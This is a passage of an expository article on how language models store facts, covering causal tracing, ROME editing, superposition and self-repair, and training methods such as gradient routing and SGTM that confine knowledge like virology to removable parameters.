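The importance of the restored vector is the probability it recovers:

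indirect effect = p("Seattle" with noise and one vector restored) − p("Seattle" with noise)

Repeating the third run for every token and layer gives a map of where the model has information that it needs for the answer.

Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single vector at layer 15 of 48, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. Vectors in the last layers at the end of the prompt also mattered, as expected, since the model produces its answer there. The effect at the subject's name was surprising because the model has processed only "The Space Needle" at that position and has no information yet that the prompt will ask for a city. The model seems to retrieve facts about a subject as soon as it has processed the name.

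At the earlier site, the MLP layers' contributions recovered up to 6.6 points and the attention layers' only 1.6. When Meng and colleagues held the MLP outputs at that token at their noisy values, restoring a vector in the lowest layers no longer helped. This suggests that the middle MLP layers must process the name before the fact becomes available.

Meng and colleagues concluded that the middle MLP layers recall facts about a subject when the model processes the last token of the subject's name, and that attention later copies the result to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any of the middle MLP layers could store a given fact equally well. Even if they are right, a fact's location is only a range of layers, and training determined that range.

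### Rewriting one fact

Causal tracing measures a trained model's activity, not the weights that store its facts. To connect the two, Meng and colleagues changed the weights of one middle MLP layer using Rank-One Model Editing (ROME). ROME treats the layer's second matrix, W, as an associative memory like the one that held the Curies' birthplaces.

The key k\* is the pattern of activity across all the layer's neurons at the last token of the subject's name, averaged over several short texts that end with the name. This differs from the account by Geva and colleagues, in which each neuron has its own key. The new value v\* comes from a search for an output vector that would make the model give the new answer, with a penalty for changing how it completes "The Space Needle is a". ROME then replaces W with

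Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*).

The numerator of Λ is the difference between the reading the editor wants and the one W currently gives. C is KKᵀ, where the columns of K are the keys already in use. Multiplying by C⁻¹ reduces the change's effect on those keys. The matrix added to W is rank-one, meaning it has the same form as vkᵀ.

We can check the formula on the error-free matrix from the first section, with Marie's key (0.6, 0.8) and Pierre's (1, 0). Suppose an editor wants to change Pierre's birthplace from Paris, (3, 1), to London, (0, 3).

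```
W = [ 3  -1   ]    C = [ 1.36  0.48 ]    C⁻¹k* = (1, -0.75)
    [ 1   1.75]        [ 0.48  0.64 ]    Λ     = (-3, 2)

Ŵ = [ 0   1.25]
    [ 3   0.25]
```

Pierre's key now returns (0, 3) and Marie's still returns (1, 2). The vector C⁻¹k\* is (1, −0.75), the same one used to delete Pierre's fact without changing Marie's. A real layer has too many keys for a change to avoid all of them, so ROME minimizes the total squared error over the old keys. It estimates C from a sample of Wikipedia text.

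Meng and colleagues tested ROME on GPT-2 XL with 7,500 false statements. After an edit, the model gave the new answer a higher probability than the true one in almost every case, and in 96.4 per cent of cases when they rephrased the prompt. For similar subjects that the edit should not have affected, it gave the correct answer the higher probability 75.4 per cent of the time, against 78.1 before. One edit changed Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine. The edited model wrote that Curie had invented the first vaccine, but it described the physicist Robert Millikan as it had before. When they made the same edit with two other methods, the model described Millikan as a medical scientist too.

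In the same test, editing knowledge neurons made the new answer more likely than the true one in only 28.7 per cent of cases, compared with 22.2 per cent for the unedited model. A pattern across a whole layer was a far better target for changing a fact than a few neurons. But ROME edits work in only one direction. Editing the model to place the Space Needle in Paris does not change its output when it is prompted for a landmark in Seattle, so that association needs a separate edit.

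### From a name to an answer

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, traced the whole path from prompt to answer in GPT-2 XL and the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J. Their example prompt is "Beats Music is owned by", which the model should complete with "Apple".

As the model processes the name, the early MLP layers add information about the company to the vector at the name's last token. The researchers checked this by listing the 50 tokens that such a vector favours most. For "Iron Man", the list included "Marvel", "armor" and "Stark". In the upper layers, nearly half of the listed tokens appeared in Wikipedia passages about the subject. Cancelling the output of ten consecutive early MLP layers cut that share by about 88 per cent, while cancelling the attention layers cut it by less than 30 per cent.

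Information from the words "is owned by" moves to the last position in the prompt. Attention heads, the units that work in parallel within an attention layer, then use it to select "Apple" from the information the model has gathered about Beats Music. Blocking attention from the last position to the subject, over several middle or upper layers, lowered the probability of the right answer by up to 60 per cent. Blocking attention to the remaining words had the most effect in somewhat earlier layers, where it lowered that probability by 35 to 45 per cent.

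For 68 per cent of the prompts, at least one attention layer's output ranked the model's final answer above every other token. The MLP layers did this at the last position for 31 per cent. Before the attention heads extracted the answer, it ranked only about 1,000th on average in the subject's vector, so the heads did more than copy it. A head whose own weights linked the subject to the answer was involved in about 30 per cent of these extractions in GPT-2 XL and about 39 per cent in GPT-J.

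This is harder to reconcile with the idea that facts are stored in the middle MLP layers. The link between Beats Music and Apple could depend partly on early MLP layers and partly on an attention head in a much later layer, and deleting one might leave the other working.

### Searching for weights that can go

Bayazit, Foroutan and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Knowledge-Critical Subnetworks in Pretrained Language Models*, made no assumption about which kind of layer holds a fact. They looked for a small set of weights whose removal would destroy chosen facts and nothing else. Their method leaves the weights of a trained model unchanged and learns a mask, with one number per weight that decides whether to keep it or set it to zero. Training the mask minimises

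L = λ₁L_suppress + λ₂L_facts + λ₃L_language + λ₄L_sparsity.

The first term is small when the remaining network spreads its probability evenly over the vocabulary when completing the target facts. The next two are small when its predictions on other facts and on ordinary text match those of the original model. The last term penalises removing many weights with the mask, and the λs set the balance between the four.

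The target facts came from WordNet, a database of word meanings, in groups of 11 to 19 statements such as "A house is a building". In GPT-2 small, the search covered the upper half of the layers and removed 1.4 per cent of their weights on average. A second version of the mask removed whole neurons.

| Removed from the upper layers | Change in perplexity on target facts | On other facts | On ordinary text |
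|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4% of weights, chosen by the mask | +590.9 | −0.2 | +0.5 |
| 1.4% of weights, chosen at random | +24.3 | +14.6 | +2.2 |
| 4.7% of neurons, chosen by the mask | +715.9 | +22.2 | +4.1 |

The original perplexities were 162.4 on the target facts, 73.2 on the other facts and 37.7 on ordinary text. Choosing individual weights separated the target facts from the rest almost perfectly, but choosing neurons did not, probably because one neuron is involved in many facts.

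Bayazit and colleagues also removed the weights behind a set of common-sense facts and then fine-tuned the model to answer questions that required those facts. Its accuracy on the questions was on average 7.3 points lower than an intact model's after the same fine-tuning. The gap was 14.4 points when fine-tuning changed only the output layer, but 3.6 points when it could change every weight.

However, repeating the search from different random starting points selected mostly different weights. Two searches for the same facts shared only 3 to 4 per cent of their chosen weights, though this is more than the roughly 0.7 per cent expected by chance. Removing the weights found by three searches together raised perplexity on the target facts by 1,984, about five times as much as removing those found by one. Each search had therefore found weights on which the facts depended, but much of the knowledge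 was stored elsewhere.

### Larger models and finer units

*Too Late to Recall* (2025) found, in every language model it tested, the two sites that Meng and colleagues had described, though attention layers took part at both. *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) reports that in models that accept speech, the middle MLP layers of the language component had a larger effect than the other MLP layers. *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) says there is strong evidence that MLP layers store facts.

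The pattern does not hold equally for all model families. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) confirms the role of early MLP layers in GPT models but finds that Qwen-based models rely more on attention. This is puzzling because the Qwen model that Kaplan and colleagues fine-tuned learned almost no new facts when only its attention layers could change. One possible explanation is that these models need attention to retrieve facts, but training only the attention layers is a poor way to add new ones.

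Other studies have asked whether the neuron is the right unit for locating facts. *On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models* (2025) identifies neurons that serve a type of relation, such as the one between a company and its founder, rather than a single fact. Switching off more of these neurons damages more facts. Two relations with little in common can share some of them, and switching off one relation's neurons sometimes improves performance on another. *The Knowledge Microscope* (2025) points out that models often store more facts than they have neurons, so a neuron must serve several. It argues for locating facts by features, which are patterns of activity across many neurons. Superposition, the crowding of many features into fewer neurons, is also a main argument for the opposing view that knowledge is spread out.

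Some single neurons seem to be tied to one person or place. In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen2.5-7B on 200 well-known people, places and other subjects. They gave it prompts such as "The role of Donald Trump" and "The location of Donald Trump", and looked for the neuron that responded most strongly and consistently to each name. For 99 per cent of the subjects, that neuron was in the first six of the model's 28 layers. The neuron for Barack Obama also responded to most misspellings of his name. When the researchers multiplied its activity by −3, a score for recalling facts about Obama fell from 1 to 0.12, while the score for Trump stayed at 0.996. Suppressing the neuron had a similarly specific effect for 131 of the 200 subjects.

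They also replaced the name in a question with "X", gave that position a vector averaged over many subjects, and activated one subject's neuron there. The right answer was then among the model's five most likely next tokens for 63.3 per cent of the questions it could answer with the name present. Activating a different subject's neuron gave 1.8 per cent. The 63.3 per cent figure is somewhat inflated because they chose the best activation strength for each subject separately.

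These neurons are probably more like the index in Teyler and DiScenna's theory of the hippocampus than like a store of facts. Yona and colleagues describe them as points of access to facts that the network holds in a more distributed form. Some entities also share a neuron, as Madrid does with the football club Atlético de Madrid, and Troy with Helen of Troy. Yona and colleagues found weaker effects in the six other models they tested.

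Many of the largest current models are mixtures of experts. Such a model replaces each MLP layer with many smaller ones, called experts, and a learned router sends each token to a few of them. The experts do not specialize neatly by type of fact. *Decoding Knowledge Attribution in Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) lists the same Qwen1.5-MoE expert among the top three for capitals, languages and birthplaces.

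Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn (2026), in *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency*, searched for the experts that matter to a particular question. They asked the same question in up to 42 languages and compared which experts the router selected when the model answered correctly and when it failed. They used two models, GLM-4.5-Air, which has 106 billion parameters and 5,760 experts, and Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has 6,144 experts. For each question, they then switched off the experts they had identified, at most 25, and asked the question again.

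| Experts switched off | Correct answers lost, GLM-4.5-Air | Correct answers lost, Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|
| Those identified for the question (about 20 and 17 on average) | 48.0% | 35.5% |
| Those identified for a different question | 7.3% | 7.4% |
| The same number at random | 5.0% | 4.4% |

Switching off the experts found for a different question had little effect, which shows that the method finds something specific to each question. But the experts for one question were scattered over many layers, and GLM-4.5-Air lost the answer in every language for only 69 of 381 questions. Switching off experts also corrected a few wrong answers, and Bandarkar and colleagues suggest that this is because the models can retrieve some facts in more than one way. The method worked much less well on facts that a model knew in over 80 per cent of the languages, and it cannot be used on those it knew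 in every language, so the facts a model knows best may be the hardest to locate.

### What should follow if facts have places

If a fact has a findable place, changing or deleting the weights there should work better than doing the same elsewhere. Meng and colleagues found some support for this when they used ROME to edit facts at different layers and tokens of GPT-2 XL. Edits worked best at the last token of the subject's name and in the middle layers. Success on rephrased prompts peaked at layer 18, close to layer 15, where they had measured the largest effect with causal tracing.

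That agreement concerns averages over many facts, but an engineer usually wants to change a particular one. If tracing points to layer 12 for one fact and layer 20 for another, the best layer to edit should differ in the same way. Deletion also requires that removing the located weights make the fact unavailable however someone words the question, which will not happen if the model has another way to reach the answer.

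## The case that knowledge is spread through the network

Other researchers expect a model to have more than one way of retrieving most facts, using weights that it also uses for many other facts. On this view, ordinary training gives no fact a separate place. Karl Lashley's experiments on rats suggested something similar about memory in the brain, but researchers can state the argument much more precisely for artificial networks because they can inspect every weight.

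### Patterns that share units

Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986) set out the classic argument in *Distributed Representations*. In a local representation, each item has its own unit, such as one for chimpanzees and another for gorillas. In a distributed representation, each item is a pattern of activity over many units, and each unit takes part in many patterns. The network stores an item by changing many connections very slightly. These changes add up when the item's own pattern returns and mostly cancel out for unrelated patterns. Each connection helps to store many items, so nobody can point to where a particular item is stored.

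Like the overlapping keys in the matrix memory, shared units let the network generalise. If it learns that chimpanzees like onions, it will predict that gorillas do too, because the patterns for the two apes are similar. If it then learns that gibbons and orangutans dislike onions, further weight changes tie the preference to the part of the pattern that distinguishes chimpanzees from other apes.

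Sharing also makes a network tolerant of damage. Hinton and colleagues described a small network that had learned to match 20 written words to meanings assigned at random. It had 20 intermediate units, enough to give each word its own, but training spread every word over many of them. After training, the network was right 99.9 per cent of the time. Removing one intermediate unit usually made several words slightly less reliable without wiping out any one word. In 10,000 tests with a unit missing, the network made 140 errors, and in 83 of them it produced exactly the meaning of another word.

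Adding noise to the connections of all the intermediate units lowered accuracy from 99.3 to 64.3 per cent. The network then relearned the words much faster than it had first learned them. Even words left out of the retraining improved considerably, although the pairings were random and so the retrained words gave no clue to the others. They improved because retraining had removed noise from weights that all the words shared. The experiment used only 20 words, and random noise differs from a targeted deletion, but the result suggests that training on one set of facts could partly restore another.

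### Twelve facts on nine neurons

A space of d dimensions can hold many more than d directions if the directions only have to be nearly perpendicular. An example is a grid of nine neurons in which each fact activates three.

```
1  2  3
4  5  6
7  8  9
```

The rows and columns provide patterns for six facts. The diagonals, including those that wrap around the edges, provide six more, such as 1-5-9 and 2-6-7. Any two of the 12 patterns share at most one neuron, so when each pattern is scaled to length 1, their dot product is either 0 or ⅓. Each neuron is part of the patterns for four facts.

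We can check whether a fact is active by adding up the activity of its three neurons. If only that fact is active, its total is 3 and no other fact's total exceeds 1, so a threshold of 2 identifies it correctly. The scheme fails when too many facts are active together. For example, if the facts represented by all three columns are active, every row also has a total of 3, although none of the facts represented by the rows is active.

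Larger spaces have far more room. If each direction is a random list of +1s and −1s, scaled to length 1, a standard calculation guarantees that d dimensions can hold at least

e^(dε²/4)

directions whose dot products all lie between −ε and ε. With ε = 0.2, this gives about 22,000 directions in 1,000 dimensions and about 485 million in 2,000.

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed in *Toy Models of Superposition* that a network can learn to represent more features than it has dimensions, an arrangement known as superposition, without being instructed to do so. A feature is a property of the input, such as a reference to a particular person. Their model was trained to compress five features into two dimensions and then reconstruct all five. When the features were always present, it represented only the two most important. When each was absent 80 per cent of the time, it represented four,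 in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon.

The reason is a trade-off between two terms in the loss. For a version of the model without a nonlinear step, the loss is roughly

L ≈ Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)² + Σ Iⱼ(Wᵢ·Wⱼ)², with the second sum over all pairs i ≠ j,

where Wᵢ is the direction for feature i and Iᵢ is the feature's importance. The first term rewards the model for representing a feature, and the second penalises interference. In this version, an extra feature never repays the interference it causes. Setting negative outputs to zero changes the balance. In the pentagon, neighbouring directions have a dot product of 0.31 and the others −0.81. The nonlinear step removes the negative interference, and subtracting a small constant beforehand removes the rest, provided that few features are active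 together.

Facts about particular people and places fit this condition well, because most text mentions none of them. Elhage and colleagues warn that it is unclear how far their results apply to real networks, but they also say that neurons with a single clear meaning seem rare in large language models.

### Why a readable fact may not be removable

One objection is that a researcher can often recover features in superposition from the mixed activity if only a few are active, as the threshold did for the 12 facts. Each fact would then have a definite place, as a direction.

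But a direction in the network's activity is not a set of weights that a developer can delete. Suppose a matrix W turns the activity of the nine neurons into answers, and a developer wants to delete the fact in row 1. Switching off neurons 1, 2 and 3 would delete it, but nine of the other 11 facts would each lose a third of their signal.

Changing W more subtly does not solve the problem. With only two birthplaces in memory, a suitable correction could delete Pierre Curie's and leave Marie's exactly as it was. Here no such correction exists, because

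row 1 = (column 1 + column 2 + column 3) − (row 2 + row 3).

W is linear, so its outputs for those five other patterns determine its output for row 1. Any change to W that deletes the fact in row 1 must therefore alter at least one of the other five outputs, even though the fact is perfectly readable.

Two methods could weaken this conclusion. First, the next layer could have a separate neuron for each fact, with a threshold that only that fact's pattern exceeds, and a developer could delete one of those neurons. But this would take 12 neurons and give up the saving from superposition. Second, an editor can spread the disturbance thinly over many other facts, roughly as ROME does. One deletion might then seem to leave the other facts intact, though the disturbances could add up over thousands of deletions.

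Blocking the direction whenever the model runs, or suppressing one of the access neurons that Yona and colleagues found, would only conceal the fact.

### Five wordings of one fact

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2025) state in the title of their paper *Capability Localization*, presented at the leading machine-learning conference ICLR, that capabilities can be localised "rather than individual knowledge". They had GPT-4o reword each of 1,000 facts four times. They applied three localisation methods to GPT-J and compared the results for different wordings of the same fact, which should match if the fact is stored in one place.

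| Method | What it selects | Overlap between wordings |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge neurons | About 15 neurons | 37.3% |
| Causal tracing | Three layers | 32.7% |
| Knowledge circuits | A chain of connected components, with 1.6% of all parameters | 7.2% |

These figures are low for anyone who wants to delete a fact, but they do not show that the methods find nothing, because two random sets of 15 from GPT-J's roughly 459,000 MLP neurons would almost never share even one. Dai and colleagues had also expected the wording of prompts to matter, so they kept only neurons that recurred across prompts.

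Huang and colleagues next checked whether the located neurons affected the answer more reliably than random ones. Doubling the activity of located neurons made the right answer more likely for 85.1 per cent of facts, against 72.3 per cent for random neurons. Setting located neurons to zero made the right answer less likely for 72.4 per cent of facts, against 82.6 per cent for random neurons. This second result is weaker evidence against localisation than it seems, because the test counts a tiny fall in probability the same as a large one. Dai and colleagues had measured the size of the change in BERT and found a large difference between located neurons and others.

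To find out what might be stored in a particular place instead, Huang and colleagues wrote 1,000 pairs of prompts. Both prompts in a pair involved the same sum, but one might ask for the answer to 1 + 1 and the other for Python code to calculate it. The parameters that responded to the two prompts in a pair overlapped by only 15.6 per cent. Yet 7.3 per cent were common to all the prompts that asked for an answer, and 8.6 per cent to all those that asked for code. This suggested looking for parameters shared across a whole type of task.

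They therefore averaged the knowledge-neuron score over a dataset and called the neurons with the most extreme averages "commonality neurons". When they split a set of school maths problems in half and searched each half separately, the two sets of neurons overlapped by 96.4 per cent in Llama2-7B. The commonality neurons made up about 0.14 per cent of the neurons in the MLP layers. Comparing the 96.4 per cent overlap with 37.3 per cent is unfair, because an average over about 800 problems is bound to be steadier than a score from one sentence.

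Commonality neurons have strong effects. Zeroing them in Llama2-13B cut average accuracy on maths, emotion recognition and code from 26.1 to 7.8 per cent, while zeroing random neurons left it at 26.6. In Llama2-7B, ten rounds of fine-tuning on these neurons alone raised the average to 42.1 per cent, compared with 24.4 for an equal number of random ones. But the neurons for one task also affect other tasks. Erasing those found with maths problems lowered accuracy on classifying film reviews by 37 points. Huang and colleagues attribute such overlaps to shared abilities, such as comprehension and answering multiple-choice questions. If so, removing these neurons without damaging other abilities is no easier than removing those for a single fact.

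The better evidence that a fact isn't stored in a single place comes from testing the same fact on different tasks. In *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026) found that during training, a fact a model acquires on one task often fails to appear on others. When they looked for the parameters behind a fact, they found distinct subsets for different tasks. Step-by-step reasoning seems to help models recall facts partly because it engages parameters tied to other tasks. *One Mind, Many Tongues* (2024) describes earlier research on "degenerate" knowledge neurons, separate groups that can each express the same fact. Deleting the parameters a model uses for one kind of question could therefore leave it able to use the same fact to answer another kind.

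### Many contributions to one answer

A network can use several of its parts to complete even a single prompt. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up the Facts*, studied prompts such as "The Colosseum is in the country of", mainly in the model Pythia-2.8b. Some attention heads attend to the subject and raise the scores of words connected with it, such as "Italy" and "Rome". Others attend to the word "country" and raise the scores of many countries, including Italy and Spain. Mixed heads do both, and the MLP layers at the end of the prompt also raise the scores of countries in general. "Italy" scores highest because both the subject and the word "country" add to its score.

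Chughtai and colleagues compare this to testing whether a number is divisible by 6. One part of the network adds a point if the number is even, another adds a point if it is divisible by 3, and the number passes if its total exceeds 1.5, which takes both parts. The heads that read the subject promote words associated with it regardless of the question, so one still favours "basketball" when the question is which country Michael Jordan is from.

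This is stronger evidence for distributed recall than for distributed storage. An attention head that favours all countries would favour Italy whichever building the prompt named, so it stores nothing specific to the Colosseum. The dataset was also small and written by hand.

Removing one layer's contribution often does less harm than its size suggests, because later layers change their outputs to compensate. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) named this *The Hydra Effect*. They tested a model with 7 billion parameters on 1,209 factual prompts. They replaced one layer's output at a time with its output for a different prompt, then measured the answer's logit, the score that the model converts into a probability. For attention layers in the middle of the network, changes in later layers made up about 70 per cent of the drop in the logit. Some later attention layers contributed more to the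 logit, while late MLP layers, which normally lower the leading answer's logit, lowered it less.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same effect in several model families when they disabled single attention heads on ordinary text. The repair was incomplete and varied greatly between tokens. Perhaps 30 per cent of it came from the final normalisation step, which rescales the vector before the model computes its output. This rescaling can raise an answer's score even if the network holds no second copy of the fact.

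In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) describe dormant backups, which are components that compensate when others are removed. In GPT-2 small, three attention heads help copy the right name from earlier in a sentence. Removing all three lowered the right name's lead over its rival only from 2.57 to 2.29, because eight other heads compensated. The researchers prove that a perfectly dormant backup can get the same score as an irrelevant component on any measure that scores components one by one in the intact model, so a developer who searched only the intact model could miss it.

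Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, think such components were active all along. They asked four models to judge statements true or false, and found that one or two neurons carried 53 to 57 per cent of the verdict. They then weakened the signal from those neurons in steps and measured how much each later unit contributed to the verdict. Its contribution E followed a straight line,

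E(λ) = own + γλ,

where λ is the strength of the remaining signal, "own" is the part of the contribution that does not depend on it, and γ is a fixed number for each unit. A backup that switched on after a failure would stay flat and then rise. Of the 68 units with a reliable slope, 52 had a negative γ, so they pushed against the signal even in the intact model and eased off as it weakened. Ahmad and colleagues report the same pattern in seven of the ten heads they could test in the GPT-2 small circuit. If they are right, much of the apparent repair is like releasing a brake, and it is weak evidence for duplicate storage.

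Compensation may also matter less in large models. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, disabled heads that retrieve names from the prompt in six Pythia models. They compared the models at the point where the disabled heads had contributed 0.5 to the right name's lead. The 410-million-parameter model made up for the whole loss, but the 12-billion-parameter model made up for only about a quarter. This task, like the one Gong and colleagues used, involves names in the prompt rather than stored facts, so it gives little direct evidence of how many copies of a fact a large model holds.

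### Deleting too little or too much

If knowledge is spread out in these ways, a narrow deletion from an ordinary network should leave part of a fact in the parameters that serve other wordings and tasks, while a broad one should damage other facts by removing weights they need. Bayazit and colleagues ran into both problems when they removed weights and neurons from GPT-2 small. A fact whose pattern overlaps little with others should be easier to remove than one that appeared in many contexts during training.

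This argument applies to networks in which training can change any weight, and it does not rule out confining knowledge to one part of a network. Hinton and colleagues accepted that the brain has specialised modules and expected distributed patterns within each one. They called such representations "local at a global scale but global at a local scale". The representations of facts about viruses could overlap heavily inside a designated region and still have little effect on the shared weights.

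The amount of overlap can also vary. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) reports that in toy models with 1,000 features, the degree of superposition depends on weight decay, a training setting that pulls weights towards zero. A developer can limit where a fact spreads more directly by controlling which weights can change in response to it.

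## The case for confining knowledge to chosen parameters during training

A developer can choose which of a model's weights each training text may change. Each training step computes gradients before it changes any weights, so the developer can discard a text's gradients for the weights it should not change. If text about viruses can change only 3 per cent of the weights, whatever the model learns from that text must be in that 3 per cent.

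Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025), in *Memorization Sinks*, give a reason to expect ordinary training to mix knowledge. They study a simple linear network that could memorise a repeated text either in a direction it uses for nothing else or by adjusting the directions it already uses for general patterns. Under certain assumptions, gradient descent ends at the solution with the smallest sum of squared weights, which favours many small changes over one large one. Changing one weight from 0 to 1 adds 1 to that sum, while changing ten weights from 0 to 0.1 adds only 0.1. They prove that training therefore does not converge on the separate direction, so a developer who wants separation has to impose it.

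### Choosing which weights learn

Most of the methods that do this descend from gradient routing. Training computes gradients by working backwards from the loss through every step of the network's calculation. Cloud and colleagues multiply the gradient by a number of the developer's choosing as it passes from one step to the step before:

G(v) = Σ α(v,u) × G(u) × ∂u/∂v, summed over the later steps u that use v.

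Here G(v) is the gradient at step v, and α can differ for each piece of text. Setting every α to 1 gives ordinary training, while an α of 0 blocks that path. The model's predictions are computed as usual. In PyTorch, a common programming library for neural networks, the change takes one extra line per layer:

```
h = layer(x)
x = m*h + (1 - m)*h.detach()
```

The `detach` function returns its input unchanged, but the program treats the result as a constant when it computes gradients. The mask m and 1 − m add up to 1, so the layer's output stays the same, but the gradient passes back only where m is 1.

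Cloud and colleagues first tried this on images of handwritten digits. Their autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and reconstructs it, turned each 28-by-28-pixel image into 32 numbers. Images of the digits 0 to 4 could train the encoder only through the top 16 numbers, and images of 5 to 9 only through the bottom 16. Blocking gradients does not stop the bottom half from responding to a 3, so they also penalized the size of the 32 numbers, which encourages the network to keep a half near zero when it isn't needed.

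To see what each half of the encoding contained, they trained two more decoders, one on each half, without letting this training change the encoding. The decoder for the bottom half reconstructed digits 5 to 9 but produced nearly the same image for every digit from 0 to 4. This separation is hard to achieve, since an autoencoder trained on only one group of digits can usually reconstruct the other group well, presumably because digits share strokes.

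For language models, they used a procedure called Expand, Route, Ablate:

1. Add new neurons to some of the layers before training.
2. Train on everything, but on selected words in the forget set, reduce or even reverse learning in the original neurons of those layers.
3. Delete the added neurons, then train briefly on the retain set to repair the damage.

The selection of tokens to route can be crude. In a 700-million-parameter model, Cloud and colleagues routed just 20 tokens, including "virus", "genome" and "PCR", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers.

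### Making the shared weights work alone

Confining a fact to a region does not guarantee that the rest of the network will work without that region. The matrix memory from earlier sections shows why. Suppose the network adds the outputs of a shared matrix S and a designated matrix R. Training on Pierre Curie's birthplace changes only R, and training on Marie's changes only S. Their keys are again (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8).

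If R learns to return Paris, (3, 1), for Pierre's key, it also returns 0.6 of Paris, (1.8, 0.6), for Marie's key. When S then learns Marie's birthplace, it only has to supply the difference between Warsaw and R's output, which is (1, 2) − (1.8, 0.6) = (−0.8, 1.4). The two matrices together return Warsaw for Marie's key, but deleting R leaves only (−0.8, 1.4). If training continues to alternate between the two facts, the error grows, and the output for Marie's key without R approaches (−1.25, 2.19).

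Ghosal and colleagues call this co-adaptation and found it in a model with 344 million parameters. The training data contained 100 children's stories repeated 128 times and 20,000 stories that appeared once. The repeated stories could change only one group of neurons in the MLP layers, and the other stories could change only the remaining neurons. Deleting the first group made the model worse at predicting new stories, and deleting it later in training did more damage. Even with all its neurons active, the model was worse at predicting new stories than an ordinary model, because most of its neurons had learned nothing from the repeated stories.

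Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM), the method of Shilov and colleagues, deals with co-adaptation by switching the designated weights off while the model reads text that it should retain. It treats three kinds of text differently:

| Text | When the model makes predictions | When training computes changes | Weights that change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled forget | All weights are on | Gradients for the shared weights become zero | Designated only |
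| Labelled retain | Designated weights are set to zero | No gradients are masked | Shared only |
| Unlabelled | All weights are on | No gradients are masked | All |

In the matrix example, S now learns Marie's birthplace with R switched off, so deleting R leaves exactly (1, 2). But R still has to supply the difference between Paris and what S returns for Pierre's key, and this correction changes Marie's reading to (2.44, 1.88) whenever R is on. The unlabelled text helps because the network trains on it with both matrices on, so R can learn to add nothing for Marie's key.

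Only a sample of the text needs the retain label. When Shilov and colleagues confined Spanish in their bilingual model, they labelled a quarter of the English stories as retain and left the rest unlabelled. In a model trained on Wikipedia, with biology as the forget set, they labelled a tenth of the other articles as retain.

The designated region runs through every block of the bilingual model. It includes the weights that form the key and value of each of the 64 reserved neurons, and the weights that the reserved attention head uses to select information and write its result. Going by these dimensions, the region contains about 1.2 million of the model's 64 million weights. The vectors that represent individual tokens remained trainable on both languages because Spanish has many tokens that English lacks.

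SGTM also masks gradients at a different point from the version of gradient routing that Cloud and colleagues used. Let neuron i have key kᵢ, value vᵢ and activity aᵢ, and let e be the gradient at the MLP layer's output. If the neuron is active, its gradients are

for the value: aᵢe
for the key: (e·vᵢ)x, where x is the layer's input.

Cloud and colleagues mask the gradient of the neuron's activity, e·vᵢ. This prevents the key from changing but not the value, so text from the forget set can still affect shared neurons. It also stops the gradient from passing through those neurons to earlier layers, which distorts what the earlier layers learn. Shilov and colleagues compute all the gradients normally and then discard the ones for shared weights, so the designated weights in earlier layers receive the same gradients as in ordinary training.

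### One module for each subject

SGTM produces one version of a model with the confined knowledge and one without it. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, wanted a single model from which a developer could offer virology to one customer and cybersecurity to another. Their method, gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), adds a small MLP for each restricted subject alongside the main one in every block. The output is

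h_out = E₁(h_in) + m₂E₂(h_in) + … + m_N E_N(h_in),

where E₁ is the main MLP, the other Es are the modules, and each m is 1 if its module is on and 0 if it is off. In a model with 800 million parameters, the main MLP in each block had 6,400 neurons and each module had 640. The four modules were for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialised code.

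Three settings control training. The "core" in the table means everything outside the modules, including the attention layers.

| Setting | What it controls | Value in this model |
|---|---|---|
| Auxiliary factor | How often training uses text on a restricted subject | 4 for Lisp, 3 for the others |
| Auxiliary spread | The chance that this text changes the core as well as its module | 0.5 |
| Core robustness | The chance that a random module is on for general text | 0.2 |

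When a batch concerns viruses, the core and the virology module are both on. The module always learns from the batch, and the core learns from it half the time. When a batch contains general text, the core always learns, and one time in five a randomly chosen module is also on and learns. This trains the core with modules switched on, much as unlabelled text does in SGTM. When a batch is unlabelled, everything is on and learns.

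Setting the auxiliary spread above zero lets the core learn something from restricted text but weakens the separation. With a factor of 3 and a spread of 0.5, the core learns from about one and a half times as many virology batches as it would in ordinary training. Removal works only if the module takes up most of the specialised knowledge even though the core could have learned it.

Implementations of these methods must also keep weights fixed when their gradients are zero. AdamW, a widely used algorithm for updating weights, can change them anyway because it uses a running average of past gradients and shrinks the weights slightly at each step. Roland and colleagues follow Shilov and colleagues in giving each group of weights its own copy of AdamW.

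After training, the developer chooses which modules to turn on for each user. Four modules allow 16 combinations. Labelled text never trains two modules at the same time, yet virology performance stayed about the same when Roland and colleagues turned on the other three modules. They have no clear explanation for this.

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is an older way to add a separate region. The developer trains a model without the restricted subjects, then trains an adapter for each subject. The adapter changes a weight matrix W to W + BA, where B has only a few columns and A has as many rows as B has columns. A rank-16 adapter for a 1,600 by 6,400 matrix has 128,000 weights, compared with about 10 million in the matrix. In this adapter, BA is a sum of 16 matrices of the form vkᵀ, which is why facts can overlap inside it.

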